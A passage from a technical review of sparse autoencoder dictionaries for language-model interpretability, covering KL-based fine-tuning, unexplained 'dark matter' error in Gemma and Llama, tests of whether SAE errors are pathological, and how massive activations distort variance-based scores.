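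The rule works only if training treats $\alpha$ as a fixed number within each batch. Otherwise KL would cancel out, leaving nothing but reconstruction loss. With $\alpha$ fixed, and ignoring the tiny constant, the gradient is

$$\nabla L_{\text{finetune}} = \tfrac{1}{2} R\,\big(\nabla \log R + \nabla \log \mathrm{KL}\big).$$

Cutting KL by 1% is then worth as much as cutting reconstruction loss by 1%, whatever their sizes.

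Karvonen compared this method with end-to-end training, using 500 million tokens for each. He trained the end-to-end dictionaries with the combined loss throughout, unlike the KL-only dictionaries in GPT-2 small. He trained the fine-tuned dictionaries with reconstruction loss for the first 475 million tokens and the combined loss for the last 25 million. Fine-tuning reduced the added cross-entropy by 20 to 50% across Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M.

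On Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of about 65,000 features, fine-tuning matched or beat end-to-end training when 40, 80 or 160 features were active, and took about half the time. On Pythia-160M, with 80 active features, it did slightly better than end-to-end training. The gap in computation could be much larger in practice, because researchers who train several reconstruction-based dictionaries can collect the activations once and stop the network at the layer they need. Karvonen estimates that for six dictionaries at a middle layer, running the network for end-to-end training could take up to 48 times as much computation.

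With 20 active features, fine-tuning did worse than end-to-end training, but its loss was still falling when training stopped, so more data or a different learning rate might close the gap. With 160, a dictionary trained only on reconstruction did about as well as the end-to-end one, though fine-tuning still improved it. This fits the two-direction example, because the choice of loss matters most when the dictionary has to leave a lot out.

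Karvonen also tried fine-tuning on KL divergence alone. The loss on held-out text was almost identical, but reconstruction became much worse. Keeping the reconstruction term therefore barely affected the output loss, and it prevented changes to the activations that the output loss would not have penalised.

### Adapters that correct the same error

If 25 million tokens are enough to match end-to-end training, the reconstruction-trained dictionary may already have had most of the right features. Karvonen tested this idea on Gemma-2-2B with several adapters, which are small trainable additions to a model or dictionary whose other weights stay fixed.

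A low-rank linear adapter placed after the dictionary replaces the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ with $\hat{x} + UV\hat{x}$, where $U$ and $V$ are thin matrices. It can't change which features are active or how strong they are, yet it achieved about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning. A small two-layer network in the same position did about as well. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require the encoder to detect anything new.

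He also added a rank-2 adapter to the dictionary's weights and got more than half the improvement. The adapter adds about 136,000 trainable parameters to a matrix of 151 million. In the decoder, it can shift features by different amounts, but only within a single shared plane, which is far too restrictive to give 65,000 features new and unrelated meanings.

Adapters in the language model itself gave similar results, though adapting all the layers did slightly worse than fine-tuning the dictionary. In separate experiments, Chen and colleagues found that adapting the layers after a dictionary closed 30 to 55% of the loss gap on Gemma 2 models, and the effect was larger on the 27-billion-parameter model than on the smaller ones. Adapting only the next layer achieved 88% of the improvement from adapting every later layer.

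Adding either adapter after the dictionary helped very little once Karvonen had fine-tuned it. This is unsurprising for the linear adapter, because it is equivalent to changing the decoder, which fine-tuning had already done. The two-layer network is a better test because it can make corrections that no decoder can, but it also added almost nothing. Karvonen concludes that the methods correct the same error, which is easy to fix.

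It is less clear what the error is. The natural guess is that reconstruction loss gives too little weight to sensitive directions, but that alone can't explain the linear adapter's success. Suppose the feature strengths are fixed, and $M$ is any invertible matrix of positive weights that is the same for every input. The decoder that minimises the average of $e^\top M e$ must satisfy

$$M\,\mathbb{E}[e f^\top] = 0, \quad\text{and hence}\quad \mathbb{E}[e f^\top] = 0 ,$$

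where $f$ is the vector of feature strengths. $M$ drops out, so the best decoder for reconstruction is also the best one for any fixed weighting of errors. A linear adapter could improve it only if sensitivity differs from input to input, if the errors are too large for the small-error formula, or if reconstruction training hadn't found the best decoder. The experiments don't separate these possibilities.

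Fine-tuning also left half to four fifths of the added cross-entropy in place, so the easily corrected error is only part of the dictionary's error. An adapter after the dictionary can't recover information missing from the reconstruction.

### Why this can fit with the differences in GPT-2

The geometric differences that Braun and colleagues found in GPT-2 small need not conflict with the idea of one simple error. Karvonen's fine-tuning starts from a reconstruction-trained dictionary, takes small steps and keeps penalising reconstruction error, so it shows that a dictionary with low output loss exists near the original one. Training from scratch can still arrive at a different dictionary that does equally well.

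His own results suggest that this happens. The dictionaries he trained end to end had similar cross-entropy to the others but scored notably lower on several feature tests, so he suggests they may have learned fundamentally different features. There is also evidence that training on outputs from scratch can use unusual directions. Olmo and colleagues cite Lee and Heimersheim's suggestion that end-to-end features have less influence because their training exploits parts of activation space that real activations don't normally occupy.

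Corrections made after reconstruction training seem less prone to this. When Chen and colleagues adapted the language model around a fixed dictionary, the later activations moved slightly closer to those of the original network. Karvonen found that fine-tuning turned the dictionary's decoder weights more than its encoder weights in three of four configurations, as one would expect if features kept responding to much the same inputs but added slightly different vectors to the reconstruction. He did not test whether fine-tuned features vary with the random seed.

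Sparsity may also matter. The KL-only dictionary in GPT-2 small was much sparser than the local dictionary it matched, and Karvonen's method was weakest with only 20 active features. A short correction may be enough when a dictionary has many active features, but a very sparse dictionary may have to learn different features.

### Better and worse scores on SAEBench

SAEBench is a set of tests for whether a dictionary's features are useful, beyond how well it preserves activations or predictions. Karvonen fine-tuned dictionaries from the benchmark's own collection for 15 million tokens and compared their scores before and after. The results depended on the type of SAE:

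| Test | What a good dictionary allows | ReLU after fine-tuning | TopK after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Detecting a concept from a single feature | Better | Small, inconsistent changes |
| RAVEL | Changing one attribute of something without changing its others | Better | Worse |
| Spurious-correlation removal | Removing a bias from a classifier by removing features | Worse | Better |
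| Targeted probe perturbation | Disabling the detector for one concept without harming the rest | Worse | Better |

The changes were smaller throughout for TopK dictionaries. In the comparison with end-to-end training, fine-tuning slightly lowered their scores on spurious-correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation instead of raising them, so the gains on those two metrics may not be reliable.

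Karvonen hypothesizes that ReLU dictionaries had more room to improve because they started with worse reconstructions, and that fine-tuning may also correct some of the shrinkage that their L1 penalty causes. Neither hypothesis explains why the other two scores fell.

These tests also depend on how a dictionary divides information into features, which output loss barely constrains. In RAVEL, a researcher might need to change the country a city is in without changing the language people speak there. A dictionary with one feature for each city could preserve the network's predictions perfectly and still fail, because the researcher could change the country only by changing the whole city.

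Several of the tests also measure information that may not affect the next token. Sparse probing, for example, measures whether a feature tracks a concept, regardless of whether the network uses it. This is more useful to an auditor than to someone mapping circuits, so a dictionary could describe the network's computation better and still score lower. Karvonen accepts that his lower-scoring end-to-end dictionaries might be more faithful to the network but harder to interpret with current measures.

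He also offers a more mundane explanation, that correlations in the training data might damage the features. Output training has to process whole passages in order, whereas reconstruction training can shuffle activations from many passages. But the reconstruction-trained dictionaries in this comparison received the data in the same order as the end-to-end ones, so the explanation requires the correlations to harm output training more. Increasing the batch from 2 passages to 32 during fine-tuning made no significant difference.

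Benchmark scores can change even when the dictionary does not. After Chen and colleagues adapted Gemma-2-2B around a fixed TopK dictionary, its best score for spurious-correlation removal rose from 0.448 to 0.526, and its single-feature probing score rose from 0.732 to 0.760. The automatic interpretability score stayed almost the same, at 0.830 compared with 0.832. A benchmark score therefore depends on both the dictionary and the network, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the dictionary has better features.

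### Output training on newer models

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe a large collection of dictionaries for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, which Google DeepMind (2025) released that December. They fine-tuned "a select few" with a version of Karvonen's method:

$$L_{\text{finetune}} = \frac{R + \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1+\beta} .$$

Here $\beta$ sets the relative weight of KL divergence and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in gradient SAEs. A value of 1 gives Karvonen's loss, 0 gives ordinary reconstruction training, and 3 gives KL three quarters of the weight. The release shows that the method is practical on newer models, but it adds little evidence about how the method affects features, because McDougall and colleagues don't report separate scores for the fine-tuned dictionaries.

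Replacing many layers at once makes output training harder to interpret, because one layer's replacement can learn to compensate for another's errors. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) evaluates transcoders trained on KL divergence one layer at a time, all together with each layer receiving the original network's activations, and all together with errors passing from layer to layer. Comparing the results can reveal this compensation, because a transcoder that had learned to work around particular errors could do well in the setting it was trained for and badly in the others, while one that reproduced each layer's computation exactly would give similar results in all three.

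Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a close parallel to the easily corrected error. They kept only the most active neurons for each token in Gemma 3 4B's MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. On their own, these neurons reconstructed the layer's output poorly and gave high KL divergence. They then trained a linear map on these neurons' output, using both reconstruction error and KL divergence. KL fell below that of transcoders, but reconstruction remained substantially worse than theirs. Adding more terms to the map improved reconstruction but not KL.

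Some of the advantage may come from training on KL rather than from the neurons. The result still shows that a simple correction can preserve a model's predictions without reconstructing the activations well, and other models showed the same pattern. But the transcoders kept details that the neurons did not. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for individual features that respond to particular two-word phrases. In the text that activated each chosen feature most strongly, the transcoder's feature responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the neurons almost never did. A circuit mapper might do well with the neurons, but an auditor searching for a specific phrase would do much better with the transcoder.

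## What dictionaries leave unexplained in Gemma and Llama

Every dictionary leaves out part of the activation, often a large part. If the network doesn't use the missing part, as with the layer 10 direction in GPT-2 small after the first token, someone mapping circuits can ignore it. If the network does use it, even a dictionary with good scores gives an incomplete account. Researchers call the missing part "dark matter", although they don't all mean the same thing by the term.

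### Rare features and leftover variance

In a July 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah used the term "dark matter" for features too rare to appear in any dictionary. He discussed a dictionary of 13 million features for one of the company's Claude models. The dictionary had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about street intersections and knew of small coffee shops. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, so there would be at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. Features for memorised passages might add many more. He thought that these rare features could be the vast majority of a network's features, though less important because they come up so seldom, and that some might be impossible to find without much more efficient training.

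*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses "dark matter" to mean the variance that a dictionary leaves unexplained. Rare features missing from the dictionary would account for much of this variance only if there were a great many of them. Suppose a missing feature is active on one token in ten million and accounts for 2% of the variance when it is active. A million such features, all nearly perpendicular, would add 0.2 percentage points to the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). A hundred million would add 20 points, because about ten of them would be active on any given token.

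Output loss, like reconstruction error, barely changes when a dictionary leaves out one rare feature, such as one for a particular coffee shop, so neither training goal does much to make the dictionary learn it. If the feature is active on one token in ten million, and leaving it out raises cross-entropy by 5 nats on each of those tokens, which is a very large error, the average over all tokens rises by only 0.0000005 nats.

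Measurements of dark matter also differ in what they count. Shi and colleagues list several published figures. Dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in a middle layer. In a circuit-tracing experiment on an 18-layer model, 39% of the influence from input to output, weighted by strength, passed through the dictionary's errors. A study of Claude 3.5 Haiku reported satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried. These figures can't be converted into one another. The variance figure can also mislead when one very large direction accounts for most of the total, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports dictionaries that left 12 to 33% of the variance outside such a direction unexplained.

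### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues studied 329 existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and discarded the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier for dictionaries to reconstruct. That left about 247,000 activations. They fitted two linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest:

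$$\lVert e \rVert^2 \approx a^\top x + a_0, \qquad e \approx Bx + b .$$

The left regression predicts only the size of the error, and the right one predicts the whole error vector. The $R^2$ for each is the share of variance it explains on the test activations.

Predictions of the error's size had an $R^2$ between 70 and 95%, and were weaker in the first few layers and the last few. On Gemma 2 9B, the researchers also tried simpler predictors, including the token's identity, the number of active features, the activation's length and the model's loss. All did much worse than the full activation, except that the token's identity did better in the first few layers.

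Features missing from a dictionary can make the size of its error predictable from the activation. Suppose a dictionary lacks two perpendicular features, one with strength 3 whenever it is active and one with strength 4. The squared error is 9, 16 or 25, depending on whether the first, the second or both are active. Adding 3 times the activation's value along the first feature's direction to 4 times its value along the second's gives the same number. Real features vary in strength and aren't quite perpendicular, so the fit is looser, but we would still expect a high $R^2$ if much of the error came from features the dictionary hadn't learned.

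The error vector was harder to predict, with an $R^2$ between 15 and 72%. The $R^2$ fell as dictionaries grew and as more features were active, but it is still surprisingly high for the difference between an activation and the output of a nonlinear network. The two-direction example shows how this can happen, because a dictionary that drops direction B has an error equal to the activation's value along B, which is a linear function of the activation. Engels and colleagues interpret their result as evidence that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces.

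The regression did more than correct reconstructions that were too short. The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, but if the regression had only corrected their length, the predicted error would have pointed in nearly the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The measured similarity was about 0.5.

Engels and colleagues summarise their result by saying that about half of the error vector is predictable. Shi and colleagues warn against reading this as half of the error's total variance, because the $R^2$ is an average over coordinates whose variances differ.

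### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

The regression on the error vector splits each activation into three pieces,

$$x = \hat{x} + (Bx + b) + r .$$

The part in brackets is the linear error, and $r$, which the regression can't predict, is the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues measured both errors as dictionaries grew. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as long as L0 did, so nearly all of the improvement came from a smaller linear error. They call the part of the linear error that disappears as features are added "absent features". At four other layers, the nonlinear error shrank somewhat, but there were too few dictionaries to be sure of the trend.

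For layer 20 dictionaries with about 60 active features, they fitted the curve

$$\mathrm{FVU} \approx 0.186 + 2.708\,m^{-0.317},$$

where $m$ is the number of features in the dictionary. Even with unlimited features, by this formula, 18.6% of the variance would remain unexplained. In the dictionary with about 16,000 features, the linear and nonlinear errors were about equal. If the nonlinear error stays constant from there, the unexplained variance divides up roughly like this:

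| Features in the dictionary | Total FVU | Absent features | Lasting linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 131,072 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

These estimates come from the fitted curve and were not measured separately. The lasting linear error is especially uncertain because it is a small difference between two larger numbers. The 18.6% is also an extrapolation, and a better method might get below it. Still, a 64-fold increase in size would remove less than a third of the unexplained variance.

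*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* had already found that error levels off above zero as dictionaries grow, and suggested that activations contain something without sparse structure, such as noise. As a check, the researchers trained dictionaries on pure Gaussian noise. Doubling a dictionary's size cut the error by about 3% on noise and about 16% on activations from GPT-2 small, based on the exponents that Shi and colleagues quote. The error from a noisy component would therefore barely shrink with larger dictionaries.

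In a slightly different account, Engels and colleagues suppose that an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense part that no small set of directions can describe. The SAE's error then comes from features it hasn't learned, the dense part, and mistakes it introduces by representing its own features wrongly. They suspect that unlearned features and the dense part cause most of the linear error, while the SAE's mistakes cause most of the nonlinear error.

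To test this, they used an SAE's reconstructions as imitation activations, so that they knew every feature in them. They added noise to these activations to stand in for the dense part, and noise to the SAE's output to stand in for its mistakes. The regression separated the two well, with estimates that correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the noise they were meant to measure and at 0.14 or less with the other noise. But the method failed when they built the imitation activations from random directions instead. The estimated nonlinear error then changed with the number of missing features, even though they had added no noise. The account therefore depends on real features being arranged somewhat like the ones that SAEs find.

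If an SAE gives a feature a strength of 5 when it should be 7, the leftover 2 belongs to a feature the dictionary already has. Such a mistake is not a separate piece of the activation that the network could use or ignore, which matters when asking whether the network ignores the unexplained part.

### Better encoders and narrower data

If the SAE introduces much of the nonlinear error, a stronger encoder ought to reduce it. Engels and colleagues kept the decoder directions from existing SAEs and chose the features for each activation with gradient pursuit, a slower search algorithm. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear error barely changed. So the weak encoder that Bricken and colleagues chose doesn't seem to explain much of what is missing, at least at this layer. The result is also some evidence against the idea that the nonlinear error comes from the SAE's own mistakes, unless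 no choice of features from the same dictionary can fix them.

Narrower training data changed the balance between linear and nonlinear error more. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applies the same split to Gemma 2 9B dictionaries trained only on clinical text. They left a smaller error than general-purpose dictionaries did, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. This fits the idea that general dictionaries lack some features, since a dictionary that doesn't have to cover the whole web has room for the distinctions that matter in medicine. It also means that another dictionary could recover some of a general dictionary's dark matter.

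### The same tokens are hard for different dictionaries

Larger dictionaries mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues predicted a larger dictionary's squared errors with high accuracy by multiplying all of a smaller dictionary's squared errors by a single number. The prediction was less accurate when the two dictionaries differed more in size. On individual tokens, too, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear error stayed mostly the same.

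*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports a similar result from comparing SAEs for attention layers with Lorsa, its own replacement for the attention layer. The two methods' errors were correlated on about 10,000 tokens in Pythia-160M. The paper suggests that both methods have trouble with very rare features, or with parts of the activation that are dense or nonlinear, but it does not test these explanations.

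Averages can therefore give the wrong impression of what a dictionary misses. An auditor who compares a small dictionary with a large one may find that they agree on a token because both fail on it.

### Putting the error back

None of these regressions involves the network's output, but Engels and colleagues also ran a test that does, on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which raised cross-entropy, and then added back either the linear or the nonlinear error to see how much of the increase it reversed.

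Adding back either the linear or the nonlinear error repaired roughly as much of the damage as its size predicted, with perhaps slightly more than expected from the linear error. Size was a reasonable predictor whether measured by length or by the share of variance recovered. Gemma therefore uses at least part of each component, since adding back variance it ignores would have had no effect.

Most of a component could still be unused. Suppose two components each contain ten perpendicular directions, each with a variance of 1. Later layers respond to every direction in the first component with a squared gain of 1. In the second, they ignore nine directions and respond to the tenth with a squared gain of 10. By the small-error formula, ignoring its factor of one half, leaving out either component adds 10 to the output loss. Both would look important in proportion to their size, although nine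 tenths of the second component's variance has no effect.

Finding the unused part of the error would require changing directions inside it separately, as Braun and colleagues did with the top principal component in GPT-2. Engels and colleagues tested only whole components, at one layer of one model. A dictionary could also lose a small part of the activation that has a large effect. Gurnee's experiments on concept vectors found such a part, but Shi and colleagues point out that the experiments did not test whether an SAE's reconstruction keeps it. Probes may also find information in the error that an auditor cares about, even if it has no effect on the next token.

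The nonlinear error was somewhat harder to describe than the linear error. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each kind of error from a dictionary with about 16,000 features. The SAE for the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its features scored about 5 points lower in an automatic test of interpretability. The size of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict from the activation. But because the new SAE failed to explain 54% of the linear error, these results are little evidence that the linear error consists of neat features that a bigger dictionary would capture.

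### Are SAE errors "pathological"?

In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (2024), Gurnee found that at every layer of GPT-2 small, substituting the SAE's reconstruction changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as substituting a random point at the same distance from the activation. The gap remained after he corrected the reconstruction's length. Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic mistakes, and that reducing reconstruction loss further might not make them more faithful to the network.

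A random point is a weak standard of comparison, though, because real activations don't vary equally in all directions. Imagine an activation with 1,000 directions. One hundred of them hold 90% of the variance, and later layers respond to these with a squared gain of 1. The other 900 hold the remaining 10% and have a squared gain of 0.1. The output cost of an error of length 1 then depends on how much of its squared length falls along the 100 sensitive directions:

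| Type of error | Share along the sensitive directions | Expected output cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random in all directions | 10% | 0.19 |
| Difference between two real activations | 90% | 0.91 |
| SAE error in this example | 50% | 0.55 |

The same SAE error does nearly three times as much damage as a random error, but only 60% as much as a difference between real activations. When an SAE misses a feature, its error points along a direction in which real activations vary, and the network is likely to respond to many of those directions.

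Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel tried a more realistic comparison, also in 2024, by moving an activation towards another real activation. They found that this affected GPT-2's predictions after a smaller move than was needed when moving towards a random activation with matching mean and covariance. But Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, identified a flaw in the comparison. Moving from $x$ towards a target $t$ means adding a multiple of $t - x$, which also removes part of the original activation. An SAE error doesn't necessarily do that, so they instead added the difference between two unrelated activations, $x_1 - x_2$.

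Directions that subtracted the original activation changed the predictions much more than those that didn't. Without the subtraction, using real activations for $x_1$ and $x_2$ had nearly the same effect as using random vectors with matching covariance. Heimersheim and Mendel's result therefore probably came largely from removing some of the original activation. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also reports that GPT-2 is especially sensitive to moves towards real activations, and the same objection may apply to it.

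Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's experiment and confirmed that SAE reconstructions did much more damage than random points at the same distance. With the new comparison, the gap mostly closed, and at layer 6 it nearly vanished for SAEs with a range of L0 values. Engels and colleagues say the effect disappeared, which slightly overstates the evidence, because the results varied considerably between layers and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why.

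The new result resolves the puzzle, but it doesn't make the errors harmless. If an SAE error does about as much damage as an equally large difference between two ordinary activations, then on average it affects parts of the activation that the network uses. Reconstruction training does nothing to steer the error toward the unused parts.

There is some evidence in favor of training dictionaries on the network's output. Lee and Heimersheim moved GPT-2's layer 6 activations increasing distances in the direction of each dictionary's error. For reconstruction-trained dictionaries, the change in predictions stayed close to that for the new comparison. The end-to-end dictionaries of Braun and colleagues had large errors, but moving along them hardly changed the predictions up to a distance of about 50. Beyond that, the predictions changed sharply. Two real activations at this layer are about 82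 apart on average. A circuit mapper who wants to know whether GPT-2 uses the error would therefore have to specify how far the activation may move.

Unexpectedly, at similar L0, moving along a feature from a KL-only dictionary affected the predictions less than moving along one from a reconstruction-trained dictionary. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that the KL-only features point more evenly in all directions, which would make their effects somewhat weak, like those of random errors. They also note that comparing at equal L0 may be unfair, since end-to-end dictionaries preserve more of the network's performance with the same number of active features.

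### An error that carries part of a sentence's grammar

The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct often appears in the middle of the circuits researchers find, so they can't treat it as noise. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post from an AI Safety Camp project, examines one such circuit in Gemma 2 2B. Given "The girls that the assistants hate", the model has to continue with a verb that agrees with "girls", such as "go". The circuit consists of SAE features plus an "error node" at each point, which holds the unreconstructed part.

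Replacing the error nodes in the residual stream with their average values broke the circuit. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP dictionaries did much less damage, in line with earlier work by Samuel Marks and colleagues. Restoring a small group of SAE features in the middle-to-late layers repaired the broken circuit completely. The errors therefore seem to matter because later layers need them to compute those features.

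One explanation is that the errors contain half-finished features, which the network builds over several layers and no single layer's dictionary can capture. The team tried to test this with a crosscoder but could not train a suitable one. Engels and colleagues found limited support for it in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the reconstructions of earlier components predicted up to about 10% of the SAE's error. If unfinished features account for the rest, this kind of regression doesn't detect them.

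A commenter on the post suggested checking whether the linear or the nonlinear error was responsible. If only the nonlinear error mattered, later layers might be failing simply because removing it gives them an activation unlike any they normally see. The author thought this plausible but pointed to another experiment. Swapping in the errors from the matching sentence with a different subject made the other form of the verb more likely, so the errors seemed to contain information about the particular sentence. The commenter agreed that this made the first explanation much weaker, though both effects could be present.

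The commenter suggested that if the linear error were responsible, the missing information might occupy several dimensions but be weak in each. An SAE would then have to use several features to improve reconstruction very slightly. Direction B poses the same problem in a network that needs it to choose between "go" and "goes". Nobody in the discussion had yet separated the linear error from the rest to check.

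The circuit's average scores can also mislead. A circuit with about 1,000 nodes appeared to recover 83% of the model's performance. When the researchers kept only the 16,433 sentences, out of 50,538, on which Gemma confidently predicted the right verb, the figure fell to 53%. Even that average described few of these sentences well, because the circuit worked on about half of them and failed almost completely on the rest.

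## Dictionaries dominated by one high-variance direction

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) weights each direction by its variance, so a single direction with nearly all the variance can almost determine the score. Many language models have such a direction. Delisle and Tan, in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on a middle layer of ten models. The top principal component (PC1) accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. Most of their dictionaries were TopK SAEs with 64 active features, trained on five million tokens of Wikipedia text.

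### A few enormous numbers

The variance comes from massive activations, a term from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024). These are single entries of the activation vector that exceed 100 and are at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. For a short text, at most four of the roughly 40,000 entries in a layer's activations were massive, always in the same two coordinates. They occurred at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2, they occurred only at the first token.

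*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that massive activations appear within a single layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them to one or two early blocks that write huge values into the residual stream. The values stay there until late blocks cancel them by adding nearly opposite values. Networks learn to do this during training. Delisle and Tan found that in the trained Pythia-160M, PC1's share of the variance rose from 5% at the input to 93% a few layers later, but with random weights it stayed near 5% at every layer.

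Massive activations seem to play a role in attention, the mechanism by which a token collects information from earlier ones. Each attention head must divide a fixed total of attention among the available tokens. When a head has nothing useful to collect, it often gives most of its attention to the first token, called an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that this token contributes only a small vector when other tokens attend to it, so the head adds little. Massive activations make the token easy to find, because normalisation turns it into almost the same vector in every passage. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues stopped LLaMA3 8B from writing the huge values at its first token, and the sinks disappeared (*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, 2025).

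A few such tokens can dominate the variance. If a fraction $p$ of tokens have the value $M$ along some direction and the rest have zero, the variance along it is

$$p(1-p)M^2 .$$

In GPT-2, $p$ is roughly 0.014, $M$ is roughly 3,000, and the variance in all other directions combined is roughly 4,000. With these values, the variance along the high-variance direction is about 124,000, or 96.9% of the total, although 98.6% of tokens have the same value there.

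The share also depends on passage length, since longer passages contain proportionally fewer first tokens. For a released Pythia-160M dictionary, PC1 accounted for 88% of the variance in passages of 128 tokens but 33% in passages of 2,049. Delisle and Tan cut their passages at 128 tokens, so researchers who use longer ones may find a smaller effect.

### The dominance factor

Let $w$ be PC1's share of the variance. The dictionary's squared error splits into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, so

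$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{outside}} .$$

Dictionaries reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly. In these experiments, error along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error. The left-hand term on the right side is therefore negligible, which leaves

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} \approx (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{outside}} .$$

Delisle and Tan call $1/(1-w)$ the dominance factor, where $w$ is the share of variance in PC1. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 holds 99.888% of the variance, so the factor is about 890. Their dictionary left 33.0% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, but the usual score multiplies this by 0.00112, the share of variance outside PC1, and gives only 0.04% unexplained.

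| Model | PC1's share | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Added cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 0.108 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 0.089 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

The Gemma-2-9B dictionary is 180 times worse than the Qwen one by total FVU, but it is better outside PC1 and damages its model's predictions less. Comparing added cross-entropy between models is rough, since some models may tolerate errors better than others, but ranking by total FVU would reverse the best and worst dictionaries here.

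Error outside PC1 does not necessarily matter. Delisle and Tan call the variance there "content", but the network may ignore some of it, as with the other parts of the error in Gemma and Llama. Their correction keeps PC1 from dominating the score but still weights the remaining directions by variance.

### Features that jointly rebuild one direction

A researcher who distrusts variance can rank features by how much zeroing each one raises the model's cross-entropy, which seems to measure use directly. Delisle and Tan ranked each dictionary's features this way and checked whether the top 50 recurred in dictionaries trained from other random seeds. They counted a feature as recurring if its cosine similarity with some feature in the other dictionary was at least 0.7.

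In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features by ablation failed to recur, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50. One would expect the opposite if ablation found the features that the network relies on most.

The top of the ranking consists mostly of features that rebuild PC1 together. Suppose an activation has the value 56 along PC1 and zero along some perpendicular direction $u$. Two features can reconstruct it exactly:

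$$100\,(0.28,\ 0.96) + 100\,(0.28,\ -0.96) = (56,\ 0).$$

Each feature points mostly along $u$, but their components along $u$ cancel. If a researcher removes one feature, the reconstruction becomes $(28, 96)$. Half of the PC1 value remains, but the network also receives a large value along $u$ that was never in the activation. The squared error is 10,000, compared with 3,136 when both features are removed. Either feature looks very important when removed alone, but the effect comes mainly from the other feature's uncancelled component along $u$.

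Any direction perpendicular to PC1 could replace $u$, so there are infinitely many such pairs. TopK training does not favor any one of them, or a single feature along PC1, as long as the dictionary has active features to spare. Another seed could therefore produce a pair whose features have a cosine similarity of only 0.08 with these.

Delisle and Tan call these features "tiles". Each model had 38 to 106 of them, and at most 2.6% recurred with another seed. A few dictionaries also had a feature pointing almost exactly along PC1, and that feature recurred every time.

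To test the explanation, they removed only the part of each top-50 feature that was perpendicular to PC1. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this did 88 to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. The test is less decisive than it looks, because the figure was also above 100% in the Gemma models, where most top features are ordinary ones that barely point along PC1.

A direct measure of cancellation is stronger evidence. For a group of features that leaned towards PC1, the squared lengths of their perpendicular parts, added up separately, came to 457 times the squared length of the combined vector in Qwen and 1.9 times in Gemma-2-9B. The ratio was about 1 for random groups of features. The effects of removing features together also fit the two-feature example. In GPT-2, removing 455 features that leaned towards PC1 together raised cross-entropy by 2.4, while the increases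 from removing the top 50 features one at a time added up to 4.8.

The problem affects the top of the ranking much more than the rest. Across whole dictionaries, more important features were slightly more likely to recur, and by about the top 150 the recurrence rate was close to the average. But researchers who trace circuits often start with the top-ranked features. Delisle and Tan chose five of the top 50 features and copied their strengths between sentences to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". This never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. When they chose from a ranking that left out features leaning towards PC1, it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases respectively.

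### Instability beyond this direction

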